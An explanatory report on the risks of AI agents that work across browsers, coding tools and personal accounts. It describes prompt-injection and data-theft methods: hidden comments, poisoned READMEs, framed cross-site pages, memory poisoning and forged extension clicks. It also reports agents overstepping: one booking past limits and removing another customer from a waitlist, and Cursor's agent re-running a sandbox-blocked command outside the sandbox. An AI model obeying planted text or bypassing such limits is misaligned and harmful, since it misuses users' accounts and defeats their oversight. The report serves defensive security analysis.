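# Risks from general-purpose AI agents that work across browsers, code and personal accounts

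## What a general-purpose AI agent is

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that chooses and uses several kinds of tools to carry out open-ended tasks. In response to one request, it may read web pages, write and run a program, and send a message from its user's email account. A single-domain agent has only one kind of tool and one kind of task, such as updating a sales team's customer records. Both are usually built around a large language model, and the same model can be used in either, so the difference is in what the model can access.

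A tool domain is a set of tools that act on the same kind of environment. Three domains matter most here: the web browser, where an agent reads pages and fills in forms; software development, which covers files, code and the terminal (a text window for entering commands); and personal and office accounts, which cover mail, calendars, contacts and shared documents. Unlike an agent confined to one domain, an agent that works across all three can carry text from a stranger's web page into a command on its user's computer, then put the command's output in an email.

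### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". To act, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result.

The model's context is all the text and images it receives when choosing its next step. At the start, this includes the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. After each tool call, the harness adds the call and its result to the context and sends it all back to the model. The model then either makes another call or writes a final answer, which ends the loop.

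Suppose a user asks an agent to follow the installation guide on a certain web page, install the audio converter it describes, and email a colleague when the job is done. The task might run like this:

1. The request enters the context. The model issues a call to the browser tool with the guide's address as the argument. The harness fetches the page and adds its text to the context. The browser domain begins here.
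2. The guide gives a one-line installation command. The model copies the line into a call to the terminal tool, and the harness runs it on the user's computer. Here the agent enters the software development domain.
3. The command fails, and the error message, now in the context, names a missing library. The model issues a call that installs the library, then repeats the first command, which works.
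4. The model issues a call that searches the user's contacts for the colleague's address. The accounts domain begins with this call.
5. The model issues a call to the mail tool, with the address and the message as arguments. The harness sends the email.
6. The model writes a short report to the user with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Nothing here is harmful, but the user never mentioned a library. The model chose that step because of an error message, and it took the command that changed the user's computer from a page whose author the user may not know.

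The full sequence of steps, calls and results is the agent's trajectory. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the model's choice at each step as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, either a tool with its arguments or the decision to finish. The model is $\pi_\theta$, the history so far is $h_t$, and $m_t$ is whatever the agent holds in memory. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different trajectories. After the tool runs, the action, the tool's feedback and the agent's new view of the environment are appended to the history, and the next choice depends on this longer record. The web page from step 1 therefore still influences the email in step 5, unless the harness has removed it from the history.

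### What the harness brings into the context

The term "harness" has no settled definition, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) acknowledges. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats a harness as a system for managing context, which aims to give the model everything useful at each step and nothing misleading. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) sets a stricter test. A harness must have a loop, an interface to tools, context management, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, so software that only tells the model to be careful does not qualify.

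Many harnesses connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Before then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed its own custom connection. A service such as a mail provider can now offer its tools through an MCP server. The harness contains an MCP client, which turns the model's tool calls into messages to that server and passes the results back. The messages are small. For example, the sample call in the release notes for the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains little more than a method (`tools/call`), a tool name (`search`) and an argument (`otters`).

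The Model Context Protocol spread quickly. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers. By July 2026 developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) says it has become the de facto standard for connecting AI services. A user can add a whole tool domain to an agent by connecting one more server.

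The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep track of something between calls can instead give the model an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. The maintainers prefer this because the model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to another. It also means that otherwise separate services are connected through the model's context.

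A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent new abilities. In the open Agent Skills format, it is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. At start-up the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions into its context and follows them, running any bundled scripts as needed. One skill described in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) handles PDF forms and includes a script that extracts the form fields. The agent can run that script without loading it into the context, which saves space but also means that the agent can run code the model has never read. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill could direct the model to leak data, and advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any that come from elsewhere.

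*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's short-term memory, which is the context, from its long-term memory, which the harness keeps in a store outside the model. That store can be as simple as a folder of text files. After the installation above, an agent might save a note that this computer needs an extra library, and the harness might place the note in the context of another task weeks later. The note may not show whether its content came from the user, an error message or a stranger's web page.

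### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the agent obeys it as if it were an instruction from its user. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the application. Someone could also hide a line in an installation guide telling any agent that reads it to forward its user's latest emails.

Such attacks can work because everything in the context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes). David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types database commands into a field meant for something like a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the visitor's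 input as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In Anthropic's version of the loop, the harness even returns tool results inside a message that has the user's role. A label marks them as results, but the model still has to interpret the label along with everything else.

Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions over any text in the data that resembles an instruction, and they can mark outside material as data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts that such measures make attacks harder but sees a good chance that none will ever stop them completely. His prediction is based on how current models work, and a different kind of model could prove it wrong. The advice to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy"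 holds either way. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. If an attacker tricks an agent in this way, the damage depends heavily on which privileges the agent has.

### Sandboxes and ambient authority

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. If the harness runs the terminal in a sandbox that contains one empty folder and has no network connection, a bad installation command can damage little beyond that folder. But the user in the example wanted the converter on their own computer and the email sent from their own account, and the agent can do neither from inside that sandbox.

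Agents also tend to hold permissions that their task does not require. Permissions that an agent has merely because it runs in a user's session are called ambient authority. If a user has logged in to a bank, a mail account and a company's document store, an agent working in that browser can act in all of them, even if its task is only to look up a train time. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes the equivalent on cloud computers. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, which are settings that running programs can read, and every command the agent runs inherits them. The NSA found a similar pattern in an MCP server for the code-hosting service GitHub. Users gave the server blanket access, so its tools could read private repositories and write to public ones, regardless of which repository the task involved.

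Goel also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, running each scenario ten times. In a scenario where reading and writing files would have been enough, the agent used the terminal in 40% of runs. In another, built around secrets in environment variables, it behaved unsafely in every run. Ten runs of a scenario designed to bring out a behaviour cannot establish how common it is in ordinary use, but they do show that the agent could reach the secrets with the access it already had, without any software flaw.

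### Where the line with single-domain agents runs

Goel represents an agent as $A = (M, T, E, P)$, where $M$ is the model, $T$ is the set of tools, $E$ is the execution environment, and $P$ is the authority and privileges available to the agent. In Goel's account, risk arises when $P$ exceeds the minimum that the task requires and spreads through the tools in $T$. The notation also helps to separate general-purpose from single-domain agents, which may share the same model but differ in the other components. An airline's support agent might have tools for looking up tickets and issuing refunds, but no way to browse the web or run code. A dishonest customer may talk it into a refund it should have refused, but cannot get it to search an employee's files, because it has no tool that opens them.

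An agent's advertising doesn't reliably show whether it is general-purpose or single-domain. Companies sell Claude Code and similar products as coding agents, but *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) classifies Claude Code as general-purpose because of the range of its tasks and tools. The terminal is the deciding factor. With a terminal and internet access, an agent can download web pages, install a browser, or write a script that sends mail using credentials it finds on the machine, even if its maker supplied neither a browser tool nor a mail tool. By contrast, a product sold as a universal assistant is a single-domain agent if its only tools read and move calendar entries.

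Configuration can change whether an agent is general-purpose. The same coding agent is close to single-domain when it runs in a sandbox with no network access and no stored credentials. The airline's support agent becomes general-purpose once its operator connects one MCP server for web browsing and another for office email.

### Three sources of harm

An outside attacker is the most familiar source. In Goel's threat model, the attacker cannot alter the agent's code or the computers it runs on, but can influence what the agent reads, such as a repository, documentation or a web page. The hidden line in the installation guide is an attack of this kind. An attacker can also use a malicious skill or MCP server.

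Harm can also come from an unintended combination of actions. Suppose the terminal output in the example contains an access key, and the agent pastes that output into the email to prove that the installation worked. Running the command and writing to the colleague were each acceptable, but together they sent a secret to someone who should not have it. This is called composition risk, the risk that tools or skills judged safe individually cause harm when used together.

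The third source is the agent's own overreach. In August 2026, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), highlighted a case reported by ABC News. An AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the booking system permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant did what its user had asked, but took a step that the user had not explicitly approved and that the assistant could not reverse.

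Official guidance tends to sort the risks by where the weakness is. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has headings for privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, which help an organisation decide what to inspect. Sorting the risks by source is more useful for choosing a defence. For example, a filter that detects hostile text would not have helped the customer on the waiting list if, as appears from ASD's account, no attacker was involved.

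One incident can have more than one source. For example, an attacker might plant only an instruction to save a detailed log in a web guide. This looks harmless, but the log leaks because the agent routinely attaches its logs to the emails it sends.

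## How browser, coding and assistant agents differ in risk

The possible damage from an attack, an unlucky combination of circumstances or an overreaching agent depends on the agent's tools. The table below compares agents that work only in a browser, only on code, or only in personal and office accounts (called assistant agents here). It describes typical set-ups, and particular products may be stricter or looser.

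| | Browser agent | Coding agent | Assistant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose text it reads | Anyone who can publish a page or a comment | The user's own code, plus outsiders' packages and documentation | Colleagues and friends, plus anyone who can send a message or an invitation |
| What it can change | Whatever a website lets the logged-in user change | Files, programs and settings, and any service it has keys for | Messages, calendars, documents, and who may open them |
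| Which secrets it can reach | Login cookies and pages behind a login | Passwords, access keys, private code | Correspondence, contacts, reset codes for other accounts |
| Whether its actions can be undone | Depends on the website | Usually for saved code, rarely for deleted data or leaked keys | Usually for calendar entries, rarely for sent mail |
| What usually limits it | Confirmation before logins and payments | Confirmation before edits and commands, sometimes a sandbox | Permissions for each app and user role |

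Browser, coding and assistant agents differ in whose text they read. A browser agent may meet hostile text on any page it opens. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, describes flaws that security researchers found in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, including one that allowed prompt injection from a malicious web page. An attacker who uses a web page has to wait for an agent to visit it, but anyone who knows a user's email address can send text to an assistant agent that reads the inbox. A coding agent mostly reads its user's own files, but every package it installs adds text written by someone else.

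Browser, coding and assistant agents differ in what they can change. A browser agent can do only what websites offer, but that includes spending money. Comet, for example, can buy goods on Amazon for its user. Coding agents have fewer such limits, though Anthropic's Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders, according to Staufer and colleagues. However, a command that the user approves is itself a program, and it may reach beyond those folders unless a sandbox confines it too. OpenAI warns on its help page for ChatGPT agent that an assistant agent with access to a user's accounts can share files and change account settings. Sharing a folder takes one tool call, and the people it is shared with keep their access after the task ends.

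Browser, coding and assistant agents can reach different secrets. A browser stores cookies, small pieces of data that it sends with each request so that websites recognise a logged-in user. Someone who copies a cookie can often act as that user without knowing the password. When OpenAI closed its Atlas browser in 2026, OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users to treat exported cookie and session files as sensitive. The coding agent's equivalent is the access key in an environment variable, which Goel's tests found was easy to reach. An assistant agent with access to a mailbox can reach private letters and password-reset codes, so it may be able to get into accounts that its user never connected to it.

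Browser, coding and assistant agents differ in how easily their actions can be undone. Programmers usually keep their code under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can quickly reverse a coding agent's bad edit. But version control can't restore a deleted customer database or make a leaked key secret again. An assistant agent can move a meeting back to its old time, but it can't make a recipient forget an email. Whether a browser agent's action can be undone depends largely on other people's rules. For example, a gym may not give a customer back a lost place on its waiting list.

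Staufer and colleagues found that three command-line agents ask the user to confirm sensitive operations such as file edits and commands, while four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Browser agents ask less often because browsing consists of many small clicks, and approving each one could take the user as much effort as doing the task. As a result, users get the fewest chances to object to what browser agents do, even though these agents read the most text from strangers.

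### What confinement gains: HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track customers and sales. Its Breeze product lets a business build agents by filling in templates instead of writing code. Staufer and colleagues say Breeze acts mainly on internal databases and the organisation's own tools, which creates "a natural sandbox that limits external impact."

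Suppose a stranger fills in a company's enquiry form and adds an instruction to send the whole contact list to an outside address. An agent that can only read and update records might damage a few of them while trying to obey, but it cannot send the list because it has no tool for sending anything. This protection works even if the text completely fools the model. Confining an agent to one system also makes its permissions easier to write down (for example, it may edit contacts but not invoices), and the company knows which system to inspect after an accident.

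A confined agent can still be highly autonomous. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze agents asked for approval of actions by default, but could run in the background with no human involvement once a customer had deployed them with automatic triggers, such as a change in the data. The team found no documented way to stop them. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested the platform's security, but published neither the method nor the results. The best public argument for Breeze's safety in late 2025 was therefore that its agents had limited reach.

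That argument has since become weaker. HubSpot's *Use tools in Breeze studio*, a help page updated in July 2026, lists tools that query search engines, tools that publish content, and tools from third-party developers. It also mentions an MCP client for connecting external tools and explains how to turn off the review that normally precedes an action. Internal data could leave the database through a published web page, and text from outsiders can now enter by more routes. *HubSpot rebuilds its CRM platform around contextual AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the CRM now captures information from calls, emails and meetings automatically, so even an agent that reads only internal records may be reading outsiders' words.

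Confining one agent also does not protect the data from other agents. HubSpot's *CRM tested* promotes a connector that links the CRM to Anthropic's Claude. A company could limit its Breeze agents to a short list of tools and still expose the same customer records to an agent that browses the web.

### One agent with all three domains

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, had a browser and a terminal on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosted. Users could also connect it to their mail and calendar. OpenAI's help page describes a possible attack in which a user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password-reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to an attacker's website.

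The attack needs private data, untrusted content and a way to send something out, and an agent that works across several domains has all three in one task. A browser agent without mailbox access could read the comment but couldn't fetch the code, and an assistant agent confined to mail and calendar would never have opened the page.

A terminal makes this worse, because the same comment could tell the agent to download and run a program that might stay active after the dinner is booked. Code also increases the scale of an attack, because one short script can search thousands of files and upload the interesting ones in a single tool call.

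In most rows of the table, an agent that works across all three domains gets the riskiest entry. It can read what the browser agent reads, change what the coding agent can change, and access the information available to the assistant agent. Limits on one domain do not automatically cover the others. A confirmation step before payments does not stop a terminal command, and a rule about which folder the agent may write to has no effect on email. The combined agent therefore needs limits designed to cover all three domains.

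OpenAI did some of this for ChatGPT Agent. According to Staufer and colleagues, the terminal ran in a sandbox with limited network access, and the agent needed approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. For logins, the agent handed the browser to the user and took no screenshots until the user handed it back. OpenAI warned that its safeguards did not eliminate all risks. It advised users to enable only the apps needed for the current task, which in effect narrows a general-purpose agent each time it is used.

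Comet had far fewer safeguards. Staufer and colleagues found that it proceeded without such approval steps once a user had started it. They found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, no third-party testing and no documented sandbox, although Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection. One reported attack used a crafted web address to extract data from services the user had connected. It worked because Comet, though sold as a browser, also had access to the user's accounts.

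### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The Index is the most detailed public comparison of such products. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were publicly available, could do general-purpose tasks, and were either widely used or made by a significant developer. They recorded 45 fields of information about each, from its price to its known security incidents. They used only public information and correspondence with the developers, and ran no experiments on the agents. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

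The Index left out domain-specific agents, such as those that only write code, so it cannot show whether general-purpose agents cause more harm than single-domain ones. It included Breeze because customers can configure it for many kinds of business task, even though most of Breeze's tools acted on one kind of environment.

The team sorted the products into three types and rated their autonomy on a five-level scale based on the user's role. At level 1 (L1), the user directs the work. At L2, the user and agent share it, and at L3, the agent takes the initiative and consults the user. At L4, the agent turns to the user only when it is blocked, and at L5, the user can only watch.

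| Product type | Number | Examples | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with agentic tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code | L1–L3 | 42 of 96 |
| Browser | 5 | Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | L4–L5 | 24 of 40 |
| Enterprise | 13 | Breeze, Microsoft Copilot Studio | L1–L2 in design, L3–L5 once deployed | 69 of 104 |

The types describe how people use a product and do not match the three tool domains. Claude Code counts as a chat product because users write requests to it, although its main tool is a terminal. The autonomy ranges are also approximate: ChatGPT Agent reached L4, as does Claude Code when the user turns on automatic approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that a single chat window can handle requests ranging from answering a question to acting on a website, so users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

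The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, and found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for only 9 of the 30 products. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a developer's published report on a system's risks and tests) that covered the agent itself as well as the underlying model. According to the project's summary, the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents have frontier levels of autonomy, and only these four disclosed any safety evaluation of their behaviour as agents.

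These figures measure what companies disclose. A company may run its agent in a good sandbox without saying so, and the team's label "None found" does not rule that out. The gaps still matter because a customer who wants to connect a mailbox to one of these products often has no published evidence with which to judge the risk.

### Who controls the model, the tools and the deployment

Often no single company could test the finished agent, so more disclosure would not solve everything. Nearly all the products in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which most of the products' makers did not build. For Breeze, OpenAI supplied the model, HubSpot built the platform, and the customer chose the tools, triggers and approval settings. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform's maker cannot foresee every use and that the customer has no way to inspect how the model behaves.

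If the customer switches off the approval step and connects a web search tool, OpenAI's tests of the model will not have covered that setup, HubSpot may see only part of it, and the customer probably lacks the skills to test it. Staufer and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test agents with the tools they actually use, and that regulators and buyers who rely only on documents about the model risk being falsely reassured. Each added domain tends to make such testing harder, because it often brings in another supplier who sees only part of the agent.

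ChatGPT Agent was the main exception among the three cases because OpenAI controlled both the model and the software around it, and could see how people used it. In principle, OpenAI could therefore coordinate the safeguards, though it had little control over the websites and outside services that the agent used. When many products rely on a few models, evaluators can concentrate on those models, but a flaw in one could affect many products at once.

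### What has changed since the cut-off

The Index describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and several have changed a great deal since. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced shared agents for teams, built on Codex, that write code, prepare reports and respond to messages. The launch of ChatGPT Work on 9 July was a larger change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) presents it as an agent for long office projects. The new desktop app combines it with Codex, a built-in browser, local files, and plugins for mail, calendars and CRM systems. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working a month after that launch.

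As a result, one application now combines products that the Index listed under two different types, and it covers all three tool domains. People were already using coding agents for other work. OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly Codex users in July, over a million of whom used it for work outside software development. ChatGPT Work can also start a task in response to an event, such as updating a presentation when new feedback arrives by email. In that case, an outsider's message both starts the task and supplies some of its text.

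OpenAI added controls at the same time. Administrators can restrict which tools the agent connects to and what it may do with them. Auto-review uses another model to check important actions before they happen, but OpenAI's announcement includes no measurements of how well it works. OpenAI says its compliance log now covers ChatGPT Work's actions, whereas the equivalent log for ChatGPT Agent left out individual actions such as use of the virtual computer.

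Perplexity's Comet is still a separate browser, and a popular one. It accounted for about 47% of measured web traffic from agents in May 2026, against 20.3% for Atlas, according to HUMAN Security figures cited in PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent*. In March, a US court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, but an appeals court overturned that order in August, as reported in PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The appeals judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its claim under computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, they reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The appeals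 court left its ruling in place in September.

The ruling concerns a preliminary order and does not settle the dispute, but for now it makes it harder for a website to use hacking law to block an agent sent by its own customer. People assessing a browser agent should therefore not rely on websites to limit it.

### Breadth is only one factor

An agent that works in a single domain can still do serious harm. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that HubSpot's Customer Agent, which answers customers' questions, could also take simple actions such as resetting passwords. A fraudster who persuaded such an agent to reset someone else's password might get into that person's account without the agent ever using a browser or terminal. A coding agent that can reach only a hospital's live database could still erase it.

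The Index offers some support for this objection. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 products, and wrote that documented incidents were concentrated in browser agents. The eight include two of the five browser products, but also three of the 13 enterprise products, the type whose tools tend to be most constrained. The difference in rates is weak evidence either way, because the numbers are small and researchers choose which products to examine.

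An agent's autonomy and permissions affect its risk separately from its breadth. ChatGPT Agent had more kinds of tools than Comet, including a terminal, but it worked on an isolated computer and asked before sensitive steps. Comet had fewer checks, so the documented safeguards suggest it was the riskier product despite its narrower set of tools. Similarly, an agent that can move any sum out of a company's bank account without approval is more dangerous than one that can read the web and the user's code and mail but can't change or send anything.

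An agent that works across several domains can cause a kind of harm that a confined agent cannot, because text it reads in one domain can trigger its use of a permission in another. The owner of HubSpot's agent can see from a list of its tools that the password-reset tool is a risk. The risk from the restaurant comment is harder to foresee, because neither looking up restaurants nor reading email appears dangerous on such a list.

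## How instructions and data pass from one domain to another

In OpenAI's example of the restaurant comment, the commenter cannot access the user's mailbox, but the agent can. Text and permissions move between domains mainly through the agent's context, files that one tool writes and another reads, stored memory, and the user's logged-in sessions and credentials. All four bypass separations that browser makers and operating-system designers built long before agents existed and that users still rely on.

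### The shared context

Once a tool returns something to the model's context, the model can pass it as an argument to a tool in another domain. The model writes each argument based on all the text it has read, so an ordinary harness cannot tell which words in a call came from the user and which came from a stranger.

An AI agent that works across websites undermines the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995. An origin is roughly one website (strictly, the combination of protocol, domain name and port in an address). The policy stops a page from one origin reading pages or cookies that belong to another, even when one page displays the other inside a frame, so someone can keep an untrustworthy site open beside their bank's. But the policy restricts code that runs in web pages, not agents. An agent that can read both pages has text from both in its context, and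 can type the bank's text into a form on the other site.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how seven browser agents handle instructions and data that pass between domains. They built websites that displayed pages from other origins, and in late January and early February 2026 they asked each agent what it could see and do there. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode.

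| Agent | Reads a framed page from another site | Reads other sites' tabs | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, once logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
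| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | No | Only after switching to agent mode |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No | No |

The agents in the top four rows can both read across origins and act on a page, the two abilities an attacker needs to steal data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated such a theft on Atlas in agent mode. The agent summarised a page, included text from a frame that belonged to another site, and entered the summary in a form that was automatically submitted to the attacker. The attack also worked in the other direction, with a malicious frame, such as an advert, taking text from the surrounding page. An attacker could use the same access to submit a form on another site in the user's name. Claude for Chrome would be especially dangerous here, because it can run new code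 inside any page.

OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The objection has some force, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether agents would obey a page by asking them to do what it instructed. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. Many sensitive sites also block other sites from displaying them in frames. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reply that other researchers regularly publish working injections against all these agents. In the top four rows, the separation between sites is now only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection, whereas browsers used to enforce it whatever a page contained.

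Firefox avoided the problem by giving its agent only the text of the outer page, and only when the user pressed a button to summarise it. Even a fooled model therefore had no data from another site to leak, but the agent also couldn't do much for its user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers until developers find a better compromise. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several such browsers that leaked data between sites or gave users false information, and also attributes them to poor isolation.

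### Files

An agent may download a project with its browser, read the project's instructions with a file tool, and run them in the terminal. A stranger's document can therefore lead the agent to run a command or upload data. Traditionally, documents have been kept separate from programs. A text editor only displays a README file (a project's introductory notes), but an agent asked to set up the project treats the file as a list of steps to carry out.

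The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months testing coding tools with built-in agents and found over thirty vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* reports that every tool he tested was vulnerable. Attackers could plant instructions in READMEs and in the rule files that agents read for guidance. In some attacks the agent wrote a file that caused the editor to leak data, so the agent never sent anything. A flaw in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool didn't involve the model. According to The Hacker News (2025), the tool ran commands listed in a project's configuration files as soon as it started, without asking the user.

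Coding tools now often include a browser so that the agent can preview a web app or read documentation. In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) describes three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser can write to the address bar. The makers of all five tools had loosened the restrictions in their built-in browsers to help the agent, and each browser failed to enforce one of these rules.

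In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, one click on a link could expose the whole disk. Researchers disguised a project as a financial report. When a developer asks the assistant to set it up as the README describes, the assistant offers a link to a page in the project. If the developer clicks, code in the page can read files anywhere on the computer and send them out. On the test machine, it collected access keys. VS Code and Claude Desktop did confine the page to its project folder, but the restriction didn't cover background scripts that the page could start. The attack only needed the model to offer the link, which the developer was likely to trust because it came from the assistant. The model didn't have to obey any hidden instruction.

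In Cursor, the attack went through the model. A web page could insert content, including a hidden command, directly into the agent's input, and the developer approved it with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent ran it again outside the sandbox, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Copilot's browser could show a false address to both the user and the agent.

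Cursor and GitHub fixed their flaws in October. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) found no fix for Codex or VS Code as of 30 October, though OpenAI said it was working on one. Anthropic declined Forever Security's report on Claude Desktop but accepted a matching one that arrived from another firm a day later. Microsoft declined the VS Code report because VS Code asks developers whether they trust a project before giving it full access. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Zorz that developers always agree because the tool is unusable otherwise, so the prompt offers "zero protection to the user". KIberblick points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for agents, so its report is partly advertising, but considers the technical details well documented.

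### Stored memory

An agent's long-term memory carries notes, summaries and past conversations from one task into another, so a page the agent read in March can affect its answer about a different website in June. Without such memory, closing a browser tab ends a page's influence on what the user sees next, at least if the page has saved nothing on the computer.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner spread statements about a fictional Alice's favourite animals over several test pages. Near the end of the experiments, Comet recalled seven of them from past chats and visits. A malicious page could have added another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also describe a more serious case in which the agent visits a fake banking site and may even recognise it as fake. Weeks later, the user asks for the bank's phone number and the agent gives the fraudster's, because its memory has kept the number without a reliable record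 of where it came from. This attack works without any instructions on the fake page, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not carry out the attack, but they saw ChatGPT mix up which remembered text belonged to which tab.

An attacker can also write to memory more directly. iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser* describes an attack by the security company LayerX based on cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the user's browser send a request the user never intended. The forged request added lasting instructions to ChatGPT's memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that another security company, Tenable, found seven flaws in ChatGPT that could let attackers extract personal information from users' memories and chat histories, and that OpenAI has since fixed some of them.

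### Logged-in sessions and the confused deputy

Browser agents inherit every logged-in session, as *Open Sesame!* puts it, so an instruction from any source can reach the agent through the browser and lead to an action with the user's authority. Access checks fail to stop this. A mail service decides whether to release a message by checking whose session the request belongs to. The agent's request belongs to the user's session, so it passes even if a stranger's comment prompted it. Similarly, a cloud service that receives a valid access key cannot determine why the agent used it.

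This makes the agent a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. In the classic example, a compiler, which turns source code into a form the computer can run, has permission to write to a system folder that also holds the billing records. Ordinary users cannot change those records. A user asks the compiler to save some debugging output and gives the name of the billing file as the destination, so the compiler overwrites the records. The system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

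The usual remedy is to make the program use a requester's permissions when it acts for that requester. A compiler can do this because it can identify which file name the user supplied, but an agent has to infer who requested each action from the wording of its context.

Attackers can also exploit flaws in the software around the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in the browser extension Claude for Chrome. The extension had nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. It waited for a click before running a task but didn't check that a person had made the click, so any other extension could forge one. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a similar weakness in five products, and some demonstrations gained access to files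 and sensors. Developers can fix such flaws with ordinary checks, such as testing whether a click is genuine, but they have no equivalent test for whether a sentence in the model's context expresses the user's wishes.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The attack through the restaurant comment needs all three conditions, so removing any one of them stops it.

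The trifecta fits many known attacks. In one that Willison cites, a single MCP server for GitHub supplied all three features. An attacker could file an issue (a public bug report) on an open project, and an agent that read it could then fetch text from the user's private repositories and publish it in a proposed code change. In Google's Antigravity coding tool, the three features came from different domains. The Hacker News describes how a poisoned web page could lead the agent to gather credentials and code from the editor, then send them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

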